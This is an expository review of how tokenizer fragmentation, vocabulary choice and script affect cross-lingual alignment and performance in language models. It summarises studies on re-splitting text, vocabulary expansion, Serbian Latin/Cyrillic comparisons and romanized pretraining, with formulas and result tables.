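Few studies connect fertility to layer depth. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) does so using brain scans of 112 people, recorded as they followed *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. The researchers tested which layer of a language model best predicted the brain activity. Across seven models, the best layer for Chinese was 1.8 layers later than the usual middle layers. Under one multilingual tokenizer, Chinese had a fertility of 2.4 and English 1.4, and adjusting for fertility removed about 60% of the shift. Guo and colleagues call this an upper bound, because Chinese also packs information into words differently. The evidence is weak at best, since the study covers only three languages, each scanned at a different institution.

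Studying more languages makes it possible to compare the effects of fertility and the amount of training data. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) measured a direction in a model's activations associated with its role as an assistant, in 30 languages. The direction was longer in languages with a larger share of web text, even after adjustment for fertility, and fertility had no significant effect on length in that analysis. Fertility still had a small association with how similar the direction was across languages. An assistant's character is very different from a concrete concept such as a mill or a skirt, but the result shows that differences associated with the amount of training data may be wrongly attributed to the tokenizer.

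In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) removed that problem by changing the tokenizer while keeping the languages and the source of the text fixed. They trained 39 models, each with 16 layers and about a billion parameters, some on a single language and some on English plus German, French, Arabic or Chinese. Every tokenizer had a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, learned from 419, 20, five or two languages. A vocabulary learned from fewer languages holds more pieces of each one, so sentences take fewer tokens. This applies to English as well, so they compared scarce and ample vocabulary for both languages, not a fragmented language with an unfragmented one.

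They measured alignment with the score from *MEXA*. If $S_{ij}(l)$ is the similarity at layer $l$ between sentence $i$ in one language and sentence $j$ in the other, the score is

$$\mu(l) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big(S_{ii}(l) > \max_{j \neq i}\{S_{ij}(l),\, S_{ji}(l)\}\Big),$$

the fraction of sentences that are closer to their own translation than to any other sentence, in both directions. For English and German, the score first reached 0.90 at layer 13 with the tokenizer for 419 languages. With the tokenizers for 20, five and two languages, it did so at layers 12, 11 and 10. Most of the improvement was in layers 0 to 8, while the later layers aligned well under every tokenizer. That pattern looks like a delay, and a shift of three layers out of 16 is substantial.

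Chinese was an exception, with lower alignment under the two-language tokenizer than under the five-language one. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that a modest set of characters covers most Chinese text, so a larger vocabulary mainly adds multi-character tokens, which help less.

Some of the apparent delay may come from the sentence vectors, which use the position-weighted average and so include unfinished words. Von Rad and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test, using the logit lens to read the answer at the end of factual prompts, such as one about the capital of France. The output generally settled 0.2 to 2 layers earlier in models with the five-language tokenizer than in those with the 419-language one. The comparison isn't perfect, because the tokenizer can also change how the answer is split, but the two tests agree on the direction of the effect. Better tokenizers also let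 a model process more text for the same number of tokens and made it a better model overall. About three quarters of the effect on alignment remained after adjustment for model quality.

The models also came to store facts in more of the same places. For each fact, von Rad and colleagues found the 100 MLP neurons that mattered most in one language, switched them off, and measured how much less likely the correct answer became in the other language. They divided this damage, $d_{\text{cross}}$, by the damage from switching off the second language's own neurons, $d_{\text{own}}$, after subtracting the damage $b$ that neurons for a different fact would have done:

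$$\text{CTR} = \frac{d_{\text{cross}} - b_{\text{cross}}}{d_{\text{own}} - b_{\text{own}}}.$$

This ratio rose from 0.10 with the 419-language tokenizer to 0.33 with the two-language one for Arabic, and from 0.34 to 0.56 for French, but changed little for Chinese. It also rose for German, from 0.51 to 0.61, but only because $d_{\text{own}}$ shrank faster than $d_{\text{cross}}$. A new vocabulary can also change which tokens two languages share. The Arabic result is the most informative because Arabic and English words share almost no tokens under any of these tokenizers, so the gain probably came from better tokens for each language separately, not from vocabulary overlap.

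Tokenizers with better alignment did not make English text more useful for learning the other language. Von Rad and colleagues compared the prediction error of each bilingual model with that of a model trained only on the other language, after both had seen 11 billion tokens of that language. On average, adding English raised the error by 0.2% to 0.7%. With every tokenizer, adding English helped French, left German roughly unaffected, and hurt Arabic and Chinese.

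This doesn't fit well with the idea that fragmentation holds languages back by delaying shared concepts, but the test may miss a real effect. A model has less to gain from English when it has 11 billion tokens in the other language than when it is learning Odia, and much of the error in predicting ordinary text comes from grammar and phrasing, which it can't learn from English. Each setting also had only one training run. Fragmentation could still affect transfer in a language with little text, where the model would have to learn most of its facts from English.

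## Splitting the same text differently in a trained model

Von Rad and colleagues trained a new model for every tokenizer they compared. Giving a single trained model the same text split differently takes less compute. The language, wording and weights stay the same, so any change in the answers comes from the segmentation. The drawback is that the model was trained on only one segmentation, so every other one differs from its training data.

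### Three ways to split a word

A vocabulary usually allows several ways to spell a word. Here is "cat" with the space before it, written as an underscore:

| Tokenization | Pieces | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | _cat | The tokenizer's normal output |
| Random | _, c, at | One valid alternative, drawn by chance |
| Character-level | _, c, a, t | One token per character |

Ghosh and Jyothi draw their random splits from the set of all token sequences that spell the text. Let $N(i)$ be the number of ways to finish the text from position $i$, with $N = 1$ at the end. Then

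$$N(i) = \sum_{v} N(i + |v|),$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ that matches the text at position $i$. The sampler starts at the beginning and picks token $v$ with probability $N(i+|v|)/N(i)$, which makes every complete sequence equally likely.

Most of those sequences are long. If every substring of a 12-letter word were a token, there would be 2,048 ways to split the word, with an average of 6.5 tokens, and only one would leave it whole. A random split therefore has unfamiliar pieces, and usually more of them than the canonical split.

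### English under unfamiliar splits

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, ran this experiment in English on 20 benchmarks. Their random splits only split canonical tokens into smaller pieces. Finer splits generally reduced performance more. Qwen2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance under random splits and 90.8% under character-level ones. Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%.

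All three models had undergone instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests. Models without it responded to character-level prompts with garbled text full of doubled letters, but they apparently still recognised the words. When Zheng and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to repeat an oddly split word, the untuned version succeeded 90.8% of the time and the tuned version 92.0%. Neither version could reliably tell an oddly split word from a real misspelling (48.2% untuned and 55.8% tuned, where chance is 50%). The untuned model seems to treat the prompt as badly spelled and continue in the same style. A wrong answer after an odd split therefore doesn't prove that the model failed to form the concept.

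The canonical split isn't always the best. Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people do, accuracy on ten-digit sums rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Both groupings produce four tokens, so the position of the cuts can greatly affect accuracy even when the token count stays the same.

### The same test in 27 languages

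Ghosh and Jyothi extended the test to 27 languages and six tasks, and re-split the whole prompt, including the instructions and answer choices. These are the percentages of canonical accuracy that three instruction-tuned models lost, averaged over languages, with the loss under random splits first and under character-level splits second:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
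| MGSM (mathematics) | 27.5 / 48.7 | 19.9 / 21.9 | 7.9 / 17.6 |
| MLQA (finding answers in a text) | 24.4 / 41.4 | 12.0 / 13.6 | 14.7 / 15.7 |
| Global-MMLU-Lite (knowledge) | 20.4 / 35.0 | 9.0 / 13.7 | 9.8 / 18.7 |
| Multi-ARC (science questions) | 24.3 / 41.2 | 8.5 / 16.0 | 9.9 / 26.7 |
| Multi-HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 25.8 / 43.8 | 12.2 / 21.1 | 10.0 / 27.3 |
| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 20.2 / 35.6 | 6.7 / 10.4 | 7.4 / 19.6 |
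| Average | 23.8 / 41.0 | 11.4 / 16.1 | 9.9 / 20.9 |

The last four tasks are multiple-choice, so the percentage drops understate the damage, because a model that guesses among four answers still scores 25%. Under character-level splits, Llama's accuracy on the science questions fell from 72% to about 42%, a loss of 41% of its total score but 63% of its score above guessing. Relative drops also make languages in which a model already does poorly look less affected than they are, because the model has less accuracy above guessing to lose.

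Random splits affected larger models slightly less. On MLQA, the loss fell from 14.6% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 10.8% for the 14-billion-parameter version. On mathematics, it fell from 21.1% to 16.2%.

### Whether fragmented languages suffer more

Ghosh and Jyothi report that languages with more fragmentation are more sensitive to unfamiliar splits. Their statistical evidence is a logistic regression on the science questions. It predicts whether the model answers a re-split question correctly, based on whether it answered the canonical version correctly and how many tokens per word that version had. In English, each additional token per word was associated with about two-thirds lower odds of a correct answer. The reduction was similar in Chinese but much smaller in Basque and Italian, at about 13%.

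Those are the only four languages with published coefficients. Each regression compares questions within one language, so it can show that English questions with many finely split words are more fragile, perhaps because such words are rare. This comparison doesn't test whether Hindi is more fragile than English because its words take more tokens.

An experiment by Ghosh and Jyothi gives a better comparison, though they designed it to separate the effect of unfamiliar tokens from the effect of having more tokens. They repeated the science questions using only random splits with nearly the same number of tokens as the canonical version. The table shows six languages whose random splits had at most 5% more tokens. The scores match those of Qwen3 8B elsewhere in the paper. The premiums under Qwen3's tokenizer come from Mehta and colleagues, except the one for Nepali, which Chaudhary measured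 in *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026).

| Language | Premium | Canonical accuracy (%) | Length-matched accuracy (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 88.0 | 87.9 | 0.1 |
| Vietnamese | 1.43 | 81.8 | 79.4 | 2.4 |
| Hungarian | 2.13 | 78.9 | 71.1 | 7.8 |
| Serbian | 2.36 | 77.6 | 75.0 | 2.6 |
| Nepali | 4.42 | 57.6 | 50.8 | 6.8 |
| Hindi | 4.46 | 66.9 | 62.5 | 4.4 |

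English is clearly the most robust of the six languages, but the premium is a poor predictor of how much the others lose. Hungarian loses three times as much as Serbian, although its premium is slightly lower. The amount of training text in each language, its grammar and the quality of its canonical tokens could all contribute, and Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that their study doesn't separate such causes.

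Controlling for length shrinks the performance gap by more than half, although the paper concludes that the gap largely persists. Averaged over the 24 languages listed, accuracy falls by 6.5 points under unrestricted random splits and by 2.8 points when length is matched. The remaining 2.8-point drop suggests that unfamiliar boundaries do harm by themselves. But the 3.7-point difference can't all be attributed to extra tokens, because a split with almost the canonical number of tokens probably also leaves most words split as they were.

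### Languages already near character level

Ghosh and Jyothi had to leave nine languages, such as Gujarati and Tamil, out of the main comparison, because Qwen3's near-character tokenization of them leaves little to re-split. Gemma's tokenizer leaves these languages in longer pieces, which allows a useful comparison. These are average accuracies on the science questions over seven of the nine:

| | Canonical (%) | Random (%) | Character-level (%) |
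|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 47.8 | 43.5 | 43.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53.9 | 46.3 | 40.9 |

If these languages had been included, Qwen3 would have looked most robust in the languages it fragments most. The table also shows that Gemma does better than Qwen3 in all seven languages on canonical text, but Qwen3 does better in six of them on character-level text, presumably because it learned these languages almost character by character.

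The drop in a re-splitting experiment therefore measures how far a split is from the splits the model saw in training, not how much fragmentation harms a model trained on the same fragments throughout. For Gujarati in Qwen3, that harm could be large even though re-splitting changes almost nothing.

### Matching sentences across languages

Of Ghosh and Jyothi's experiments, a retrieval test comes closest to measuring shared concepts. For each sentence, they took the model's final vector at the last token and found the most similar vector among sentences in another language. The score is the share of sentences matched to their own translation.

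Canonical tokenization gave the best scores in all three models. European languages with plenty of training text scored highest and also lost the most under other splits. Thai was the most sensitive language, Chinese, Japanese and Korean were more robust, and Yoruba scored poorly under every tokenization. The losses don't follow the order of fragmentation, since the European languages are among the least fragmented, but their high scores also left more room to drop.

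Re-splitting therefore disturbs the match between the model's internal representations of translations, as well as its answers. But the test uses the final layer, where the model is preparing its next token, while shared features are most common in the middle layers. A model could form the same concept from both splits and still have different final-layer states at the end of the sentence.

### Training on English splits

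Ghosh and Jyothi also tried to make a model less sensitive. They used LoRA, a method that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, on 1,116 English science questions. Some versions of the training set repeated each question in its canonical form, and others included many different splits of it. The test covered all the languages:

| Training | Canonical (%) | Random (%) | Character-level (%) | Relative loss, random | Relative loss, character-level |
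|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 71.8 | 66.0 | 8.5% | 16.0% |
| 30 canonical copies | 81.2 | 73.7 | 67.9 | 9.4% | 16.5% |
| 30 copies with varied splits | 81.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 | 8.6% | 15.5% |

Training on varied splits raised accuracy by about three points under every kind of split, and the gain carried over from English to other languages. The paper presents this training as an effective remedy for tokenization sensitivity, but the relative loss hardly changed. Most of the improvement also appeared after training on canonical copies alone, so the model seems mainly to have become better at the task. Varied splits added about one point on re-split text.

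### Recovering words from single characters

*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* investigates how models cope with English in single characters. The study compares the vector $h_j^{(\ell)}$ at each character position $j$ and layer $\ell$ with the model's input embeddings, and lists the five best-matching tokens. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of distinct canonical tokens in the prompt and $\mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}$ the set of tokens listed at any position, the recovery score is

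$$R^{(\ell)} = \frac{|\mathcal{T} \cap \mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}|}{|\mathcal{T}|}.$$

A score of 1 means that every token the tokenizer would normally have produced is readable somewhere in that layer. Counting only matches within a word's own characters lowered the scores slightly and left the pattern across layers the same. The ranges below cover four multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Model | Highest recovery in any layer | Accuracy lost under character-level splits |
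|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96–97% | 3.5 to 7.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51–55% | 2.3 to 9.1 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56–71% | 30.8 to 35.8 points |

Gemma recovers most words in its early layers. Llama recovers about a quarter of them early and most of the rest in the middle to late layers. Late recovery alone doesn't explain why Llama does badly, because Qwen also recovers words in two stages and reaches a lower peak than Llama, yet loses far less accuracy. Qwen may hold words in a form that doesn't resemble its input embeddings. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* finds that early recovery is associated with robustness among models of one family, but does not explain the differences between families.

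The study then tests whether the model needs the recovered words. For a canonical token with direction $w$ in the output embeddings, the experimenters changed the vector $h$ at each of its characters to

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot w)\,w,$$

which removes the part of $h$ that points along $w$ if $w$ has length 1. They did this from a chosen layer to the end of the network. Starting in an early layer greatly reduced accuracy, and starting late barely affected it. In Llama, removing the early quarter of the words did serious harm, while the much larger number that became readable later could go without much effect.

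An intervention that starts early also changes more layers, which accounts for some of the difference, so the harmless late removals are more informative. By that depth, the model has already extracted the information it uses from the words, and a word that becomes readable only then probably contributes little to the answer. The layer-budget argument predicts this kind of failure for words that the model assembles too late.

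Similarly, blocking attention between characters of the same canonical token in the early layers hurt answers much more than blocking it in the late layers. Blocking it in just the first five layers lowered recovery in all three models.

All of this evidence comes from English, where canonical tokens are mostly words. Qwen3's canonical tokens for Gujarati are roughly characters, so a model could have a recovery score close to 1 in Gujarati without assembling any words.

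### Adding tokens to a trained model

If splitting text into extra tokens holds a language back, splitting it into fewer should help. Mehta and colleagues tried this with vocabulary expansion, which adds new tokens to a trained model. They used two methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B, one language at a time. Tokens2Words, which Kaplan and colleagues developed, adds whole words that the model can already assemble from fragments. FragMend, Mehta and colleagues' extension of it, also adds parts of words.

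Each new token needs an embedding. Both methods take the vector from the earliest layer at which the model could write out the word or word part, and convert it into an embedding with a mapping learned from the existing vocabulary. Mehta and colleagues then trained the new tokens' embeddings on a small amount of text and kept every other weight fixed.

FragMend's vocabulary encoded the expanded models' own translations in 38% fewer tokens than the original vocabulary for Hindi, 40% fewer for Gujarati and 47% fewer for Odia. If the token count of ordinary Odia text fell by the same share, its tokenization premium would drop from 9.8 to about 5.

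Accuracy did not rise with these savings. Belebele asks multiple-choice questions about a passage, and SIB200 asks for the topic of a sentence (scored by F1):

| Language | Belebele, original | Tokens2Words | FragMend | SIB200, original | Tokens2Words | FragMend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian | 93.9 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 85.8 | 85.9 | 86.1 |
| Persian | 87.7 | 77.9 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 84.0 | 83.5 |
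| Hindi | 80.9 | 72.9 | 70.8 | 85.3 | 81.8 | 81.5 |
| Gujarati | 79.6 | 75.0 | 68.9 | 82.8 | 84.5 | 83.9 |
| Odia | 81.9 | 73.0 | 63.0 | 86.0 | 82.3 | 78.5 |
| Burmese | 76.0 | 72.8 | 61.6 | 81.9 | 82.6 | 79.6 |

Reading comprehension got worse in all eleven languages tested, including the five not shown here. Topic classification held up better, with small gains for Gujarati. A few recognisable words are often enough to identify a topic, so the new tokens probably keep a word's general meaning but lose some of the detail needed to answer questions about a passage.

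The expanded models also made little use of the new tokens when generating text. Their Hindi output used only 12% fewer tokens, a third of the possible reduction, because the models kept producing the old fragments.

One cause of the losses is that the software matches new tokens before it applies the tokenizer's ordinary merges, so a new token can break up a word that the tokenizer used to handle well. In Mehta and colleagues' example, the tokenizer splits "development" into "deve", "lop" and "ment", but adding "elop" changes the split to "de", "v", "elop" and "ment". Excluding new tokens shorter than three characters changed the token count by only about 1%, yet it raised FragMend's Belebele score from 49.0 to 62.5 in Odia and from 55.0 to 68.2 in Gujarati.

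The results show that shorter input alone doesn't improve a trained model, but fragmentation may still have hindered learning during training. The frozen layers learned to combine a word's pieces over several steps before representing its meaning, and they can't perform a different function just because the word is now a single token. Any layers that vocabulary expansion frees from this process remain unused until further training gives them a new function.

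Even merging the bytes of each character into a single token can change a frozen model's final vectors. Churchill and Skiena gave each new character token the average of its pieces' embeddings, then compared the model's averaged final vectors before and after the change. The cosine similarity was 0.98 for traditional Chinese but only 0.62 for Amharic. They did not test the model's performance on any task.

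### Training the whole model on the new tokens

Chaudhary trained all the weights of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, not just the embeddings, on a further gigabyte of Nepali and a gigabyte of English. He used three tokenizers: the original, one with 32,000 added merges, and one with 32,000 merges and a corrected rule for splitting text before merging. The original rule cuts Nepali words at vowel signs, so added merges can't bring the premium below about 2.2. With the corrected rule, the premium fell to 1.01.

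Chaudhary measured performance in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to predict each byte of unseen text. Lower is better, and the unit doesn't depend on the tokenizer. The original, most fragmented tokenizer had the best Nepali score in both models under every training recipe tested. With the same training text, the corrected tokenizer was slightly worse than the one with added merges alone, by 0.025 bits on Llama and 0.012 on Qwen. Text split into fewer tokens takes fewer training steps, and when Chaudhary matched the number of steps, the corrected tokenizer did better than the one with added merges alone on Qwen but not on Llama.

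Other results are mixed. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) adapted Llama 3.2 to Estonian and cut training time by 26%. The 1-billion-parameter model performed about as well as it did with the original tokenizer, but the 3-billion-parameter model was slightly worse at reading comprehension and at translating from English. *Efficient Continual Pre-training of LLMs for Low-resource Languages* (2024) found that added vocabulary improved results only in Indian languages that the tokenizer heavily fragments. Bodo, which has little training text but shares the Devanagari script with Hindi, is less fragmented and did not benefit.

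Gains after tokenizer expansion are hard to attribute to the new tokens, because developers usually add training text at the same time. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that text takes fewer tokens and multilingual performance improves, and attributes the improved performance to the new data.

Chaudhary's training may also have been too short to overcome what the model had learned with its original tokenization. He cites an experiment in which a model given a new tokenizer for computer code recovered only after about 50 billion tokens, whereas his two gigabytes of text can't contain more than 2 billion. He also cites Regmi and colleagues, who did find a benefit when they trained small models from scratch on less fragmented text. Correcting the splitting rule cut Nepali from 4.78 to 1.58 tokens per word and lowered bits per byte by 4.4%.

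## The same language under different scripts and tokenizers

Serbian speakers write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a simple table of letters converts one into the other. For example, "škola" and "школа" are the same word, meaning "school". The two versions of a sentence share almost no tokens, so a model has to map different embeddings to the same meaning. Comparing the two versions tests the effect of token identity, but it tests fragmentation only if one script also takes more tokens than the other.

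### Serbian sentences in Latin and Cyrillic

Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, prepared 30 sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Karne ran them through five of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and used sparse autoencoders to list the features active at each sentence's last token. If $A$ and $B$ are the lists for two sentences, the overlap between them is

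$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. Averaged over all models, the overlap was 0.58 for the same sentence in two scripts, 0.47 when the wording changed along with the script, and 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. Model size made a large difference:

| Serbian sentences compared | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
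|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, two scripts | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrase, same script | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Paraphrase, two scripts | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentence, same script | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated sentence, two scripts | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

Karne concludes that changing the script alters the features less than rewording the sentence does. This is true of models with 4 billion parameters or more, but the opposite is true of the smallest model. In that model, a sentence overlaps only slightly more with its own version in the other script (0.50) than with an unrelated sentence in the same script (0.48). In the largest model, unrelated sentences overlap equally little whether or not they share a script, so script has almost no effect on the features at that size.

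The experiment shows that a large model can activate much the same features from different tokens. But the two versions of a sentence differed in length by only one or two tokens on average, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when one version takes many more tokens.

The choice of the last token also matters. Karne writes that the two scripts share no tokens, but doesn't say whether the sentences ended in full stops. If they did, the last token was the same in both scripts, and any features for punctuation would raise every score in the table. This may partly explain why unrelated sentences overlap so much in the small models. It can't explain why matching sentences overlap more than unrelated ones, since all would end in the same token. But at a full stop the model has already processed every word, so the active features probably describe the sentence as a whole. The model could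 represent the whole sentence the same way in both scripts even if it assembled some Cyrillic words later than their Latin versions.

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, repeated the comparison with 300 professionally translated sentences and all 62 layers of the 27-billion-parameter model, again at the last token. This time the Cyrillic versions were noticeably longer, averaging 45.0 tokens against 39.5 for Latin. The overlap between scripts was 0.73, which isn't comparable with the earlier 0.65 because these autoencoders had a quarter as many features. The overlap was 0.63 between different wordings of an English sentence and 0.50 between Serbian and Russian versions.

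Sentences with a larger difference in token count had slightly less overlap between scripts, but the difference accounted for only about 3% of the variation in overlap. Karne concludes that tokenization isn't an important cause. That seems right for a 14% difference in token count, but the result is weak evidence about Hindi or Odia, which can take several times as many tokens as English.

### Script differences in the late layers

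The larger study also followed individual features. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose automatically generated labels described a topic, such as "Olympic athletes". The table shows how often these features failed to activate on other versions of the same sentence:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
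|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The gap between the scripts is negligible at layer 16 and widens towards the output. If the extra Cyrillic tokens only delayed the concepts, the gap should be widest in the early layers and close later. Karne suggests that the model was trained on less Serbian in Cyrillic, and cites a 2016 estimate that about 70% of Serbian usage is in Latin script. Another possibility is that the late layers are preparing the next token, which would normally be in the same script as the sentence. Some features would then differ between scripts even if the model represented the meaning of both versions equally well.

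*The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) also places script in the late layers. It compared Hindi and Arabic sentences in their native scripts with the same sentences in Latin letters. In Llama 3.1 8B, the averaged vectors of the two versions became less similar with depth. Copying the activations of five attention heads, most of them near the output, from a Devanagari prompt into a romanized one made the model answer in Devanagari every time, as long as the copying was repeated at each new token. A classifier could barely tell the scripts apart in the early layers, but it probably missed information that was there. The two scripts share almost no tokens, and Martins and Dunn could identify languages from the first layer onward.

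In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) compared the neurons and autoencoder features associated with a language in its native script with those associated with a romanized version. The overlap was typically below 0.3, and the romanized text shared almost no such units with English either. This need not contradict the Serbian results, because a model can keep separate units for recognising Hindi in two scripts and still use common ones for what the sentences mean. Verma and colleagues selected units active mainly in one language, which excludes most concept features. They also romanized the text by machine, producing spellings that people seldom use online.

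### A script that takes three times as many tokens

*The Script Tax* (Dixit and Dixit, 2026) tested mBERT and XLM-R, two older multilingual models that learn by predicting hidden tokens, on the same text in two orthographies that differ widely in fertility, the average number of tokens per word. One orthography took 2.10 to 2.35 tokens per word, and the other took 6.73 to 6.85. The paper describes the second as about 3.4 times as long, but these averages give ratios of 2.9 and 3.3.

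Their measure of how well each model predicts the text is bits per character,

$$\mathrm{BPC} = \frac{\mathrm{NLL}}{\ln 2} \cdot \frac{|M|}{C},$$

where NLL is the average loss on a hidden token, $|M|$ is the number of hidden tokens and $C$ is the number of characters. Dividing by characters is sensible, because small fragments are easier to guess and would otherwise make fragmented text look easy. The cost rose from 8.06 to 9.65 bits for mBERT, an increase of 20%, and from 12.19 to 17.94 bits for XLM-R, an increase of 47%.

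These values are implausibly high. Guessing uniformly at random from XLM-R's vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens would give a loss of about 18 bits per token. Even on the less fragmented text, 12.19 bits per character is worse than random guessing unless the tokens average under 1.5 characters. Either the calculation contains an error, or neither version closely resembled the text XLM-R had learned to predict.

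The conversion between orthographies was also unreliable. Converting the text and back introduced errors equal to 31% of its characters, though Dixit and Dixit treat this result as reassuring. They don't name the language or the scripts, so readers can't tell how familiar each version was to the models. The study shows that fragmented text can be slow to process, with speed falling from 3.8 to 0.23 sentences per second. But it doesn't separate the effect of fragmentation on prediction from the effects of an unfamiliar script and a faulty conversion.

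### Pretraining on romanized text

Familiarity is less of a problem if each model trains from the start on the form of text it is tested on. In *One Form to Transfer Them All*, Zhang, Jencks and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same 21.7 billion words in three forms: native script, romanized text, and the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), which records pronunciation. The eight languages formed four pairs: English and Spanish, Russian and Polish, Hindi and Urdu, and Tamil and Malayalam. Each form had its own vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and the largest models had about a billion parameters.

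The same words took 50 billion tokens in native script but only 33 billion in either of the other forms. On translated sentences, Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam took roughly three times as many tokens in native script as in Latin letters. Part of this gap may come from a splitting rule that cuts words at vowel signs, which romanization turns into ordinary letters. If so, a better rule could remove some of the extra tokens without changing the script. The splitting rule wouldn't explain Urdu, which also took far more tokens in native script in the training text, though not in the translated sentences.

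Romanization changed vocabulary overlap as well. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each token $t$ occurs in equal amounts of text in two languages, $c_1(t)$ and $c_2(t)$, and calculated

$$J_w = \frac{\sum_t \min\big(c_1(t), c_2(t)\big)}{\sum_t \max\big(c_1(t), c_2(t)\big)}.$$

In native script, only English and Spanish had much overlap. Romanization raised the overlap between Russian and Polish, and between Tamil and Malayalam, to about the same level. It helped Hindi and Urdu less, probably because Urdu spelling leaves out most short vowels. IPA restores those vowels, and it gave Hindi and Urdu the most overlap.

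Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on three tasks: summarising text, judging whether one sentence follows from another (inference), and identifying what a user wants from a short request (intent). For inference and intent, the table shows how many F1 points romanized models gained over native-script models:

| Language | Inference, largest model | Intent, smallest model | Intent, largest model |
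|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.6 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Spanish | 2.7 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Russian | 1.8 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Polish | 0.4 | 6.4 | 2.3 |
| Hindi | 2.5 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Urdu | 1.8 | 10.4 | 2.8 |
| Tamil | 1.4 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Malayalam | 2.2 | 5.7 | 0.3 |

English gains about as much as Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam, even though romanization leaves English text unchanged. This suggests that shorter token sequences are not the main benefit, since they should help the other three languages most. English may gain because the tokenizer no longer uses vocabulary entries for other scripts, or because English shares more of its tokens with other languages during training. The average gain on intent shrinks from 5.7 points to 2.0 as the models grow, so the paper's finding that the advantage widens with scale applies mainly to languages that were not in the training data.

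Script coverage mattered a great deal for those languages. Without any training on the new language, the largest romanized model scored 31.2 on intent in Bengali, against 3.6 for the native-script model, and 19.3 in Greek, against 11.6. The native-script model's training data had little or no text in either script. It did slightly better than the romanized model in Arabic (15.7 against 13.3), whose script was in its training data through Urdu. Romanization still raised the French score by eight points, even though both models received French in Latin letters.

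Smaller models trained on one pair of languages at a time come closer to separating the number of tokens from their identity. This table shows how well intent recognition transferred from one language of a pair to the other, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Pair | Native script | Romanized | IPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Spanish | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Russian and Polish | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
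| Hindi and Urdu | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Tamil and Malayalam | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Romanization and IPA shorten Hindi text by similar amounts, but only IPA produces a large token overlap and much transfer between Hindi and Urdu. Sharing tokens therefore appears to matter more here than having fewer of them. The contrast is weaker on inference, where native script scores 0.34, romanized text 0.51 and IPA 0.64, so romanization's shorter text or smaller overlap may also help. The figures are the best of several runs at the smallest model size, and they are evidence about overlap only if the tokenizers for single language pairs behave like the one for all eight languages.

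Romanizing text after pretraining usually lowered performance. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest native-script model on romanized text, its average intent score in the eight training languages was 64.0, compared with 82.9 after fine-tuning in native script. As with resplit text, the model had to work with a form it hadn't learned.

Adding romanized text to the training data while keeping the original script does less than replacing the script. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Transliterations Improve Crosslingual Alignment*, tried this with models for Hindi and Urdu and for Polish and Ukrainian. Translated sentences became more similar inside the models, but so did unrelated sentences, so a rise in similarity alone is poor evidence of shared concepts. The share of Hindi sentences that the model matched to their Urdu translations went from 52.7% to 50.9% on one test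 set and from 83.5% to 84.0% on the other. It rose to 70.2% and 85.2% when they also trained the model to place each sentence closer to its own transliteration than to those of other sentences.

### Word structure and the amount of training data

Language models tend to do worse in agglutinative languages, such as Turkish, which build long words from strings of endings that each carry one meaning. They do better in fusional languages, such as English by this classification, where one ending often carries several meanings. Tokenization is a plausible cause, because long words are more likely to be split into many pieces. In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) tested this explanation against two others, using models that were each trained on a single language.

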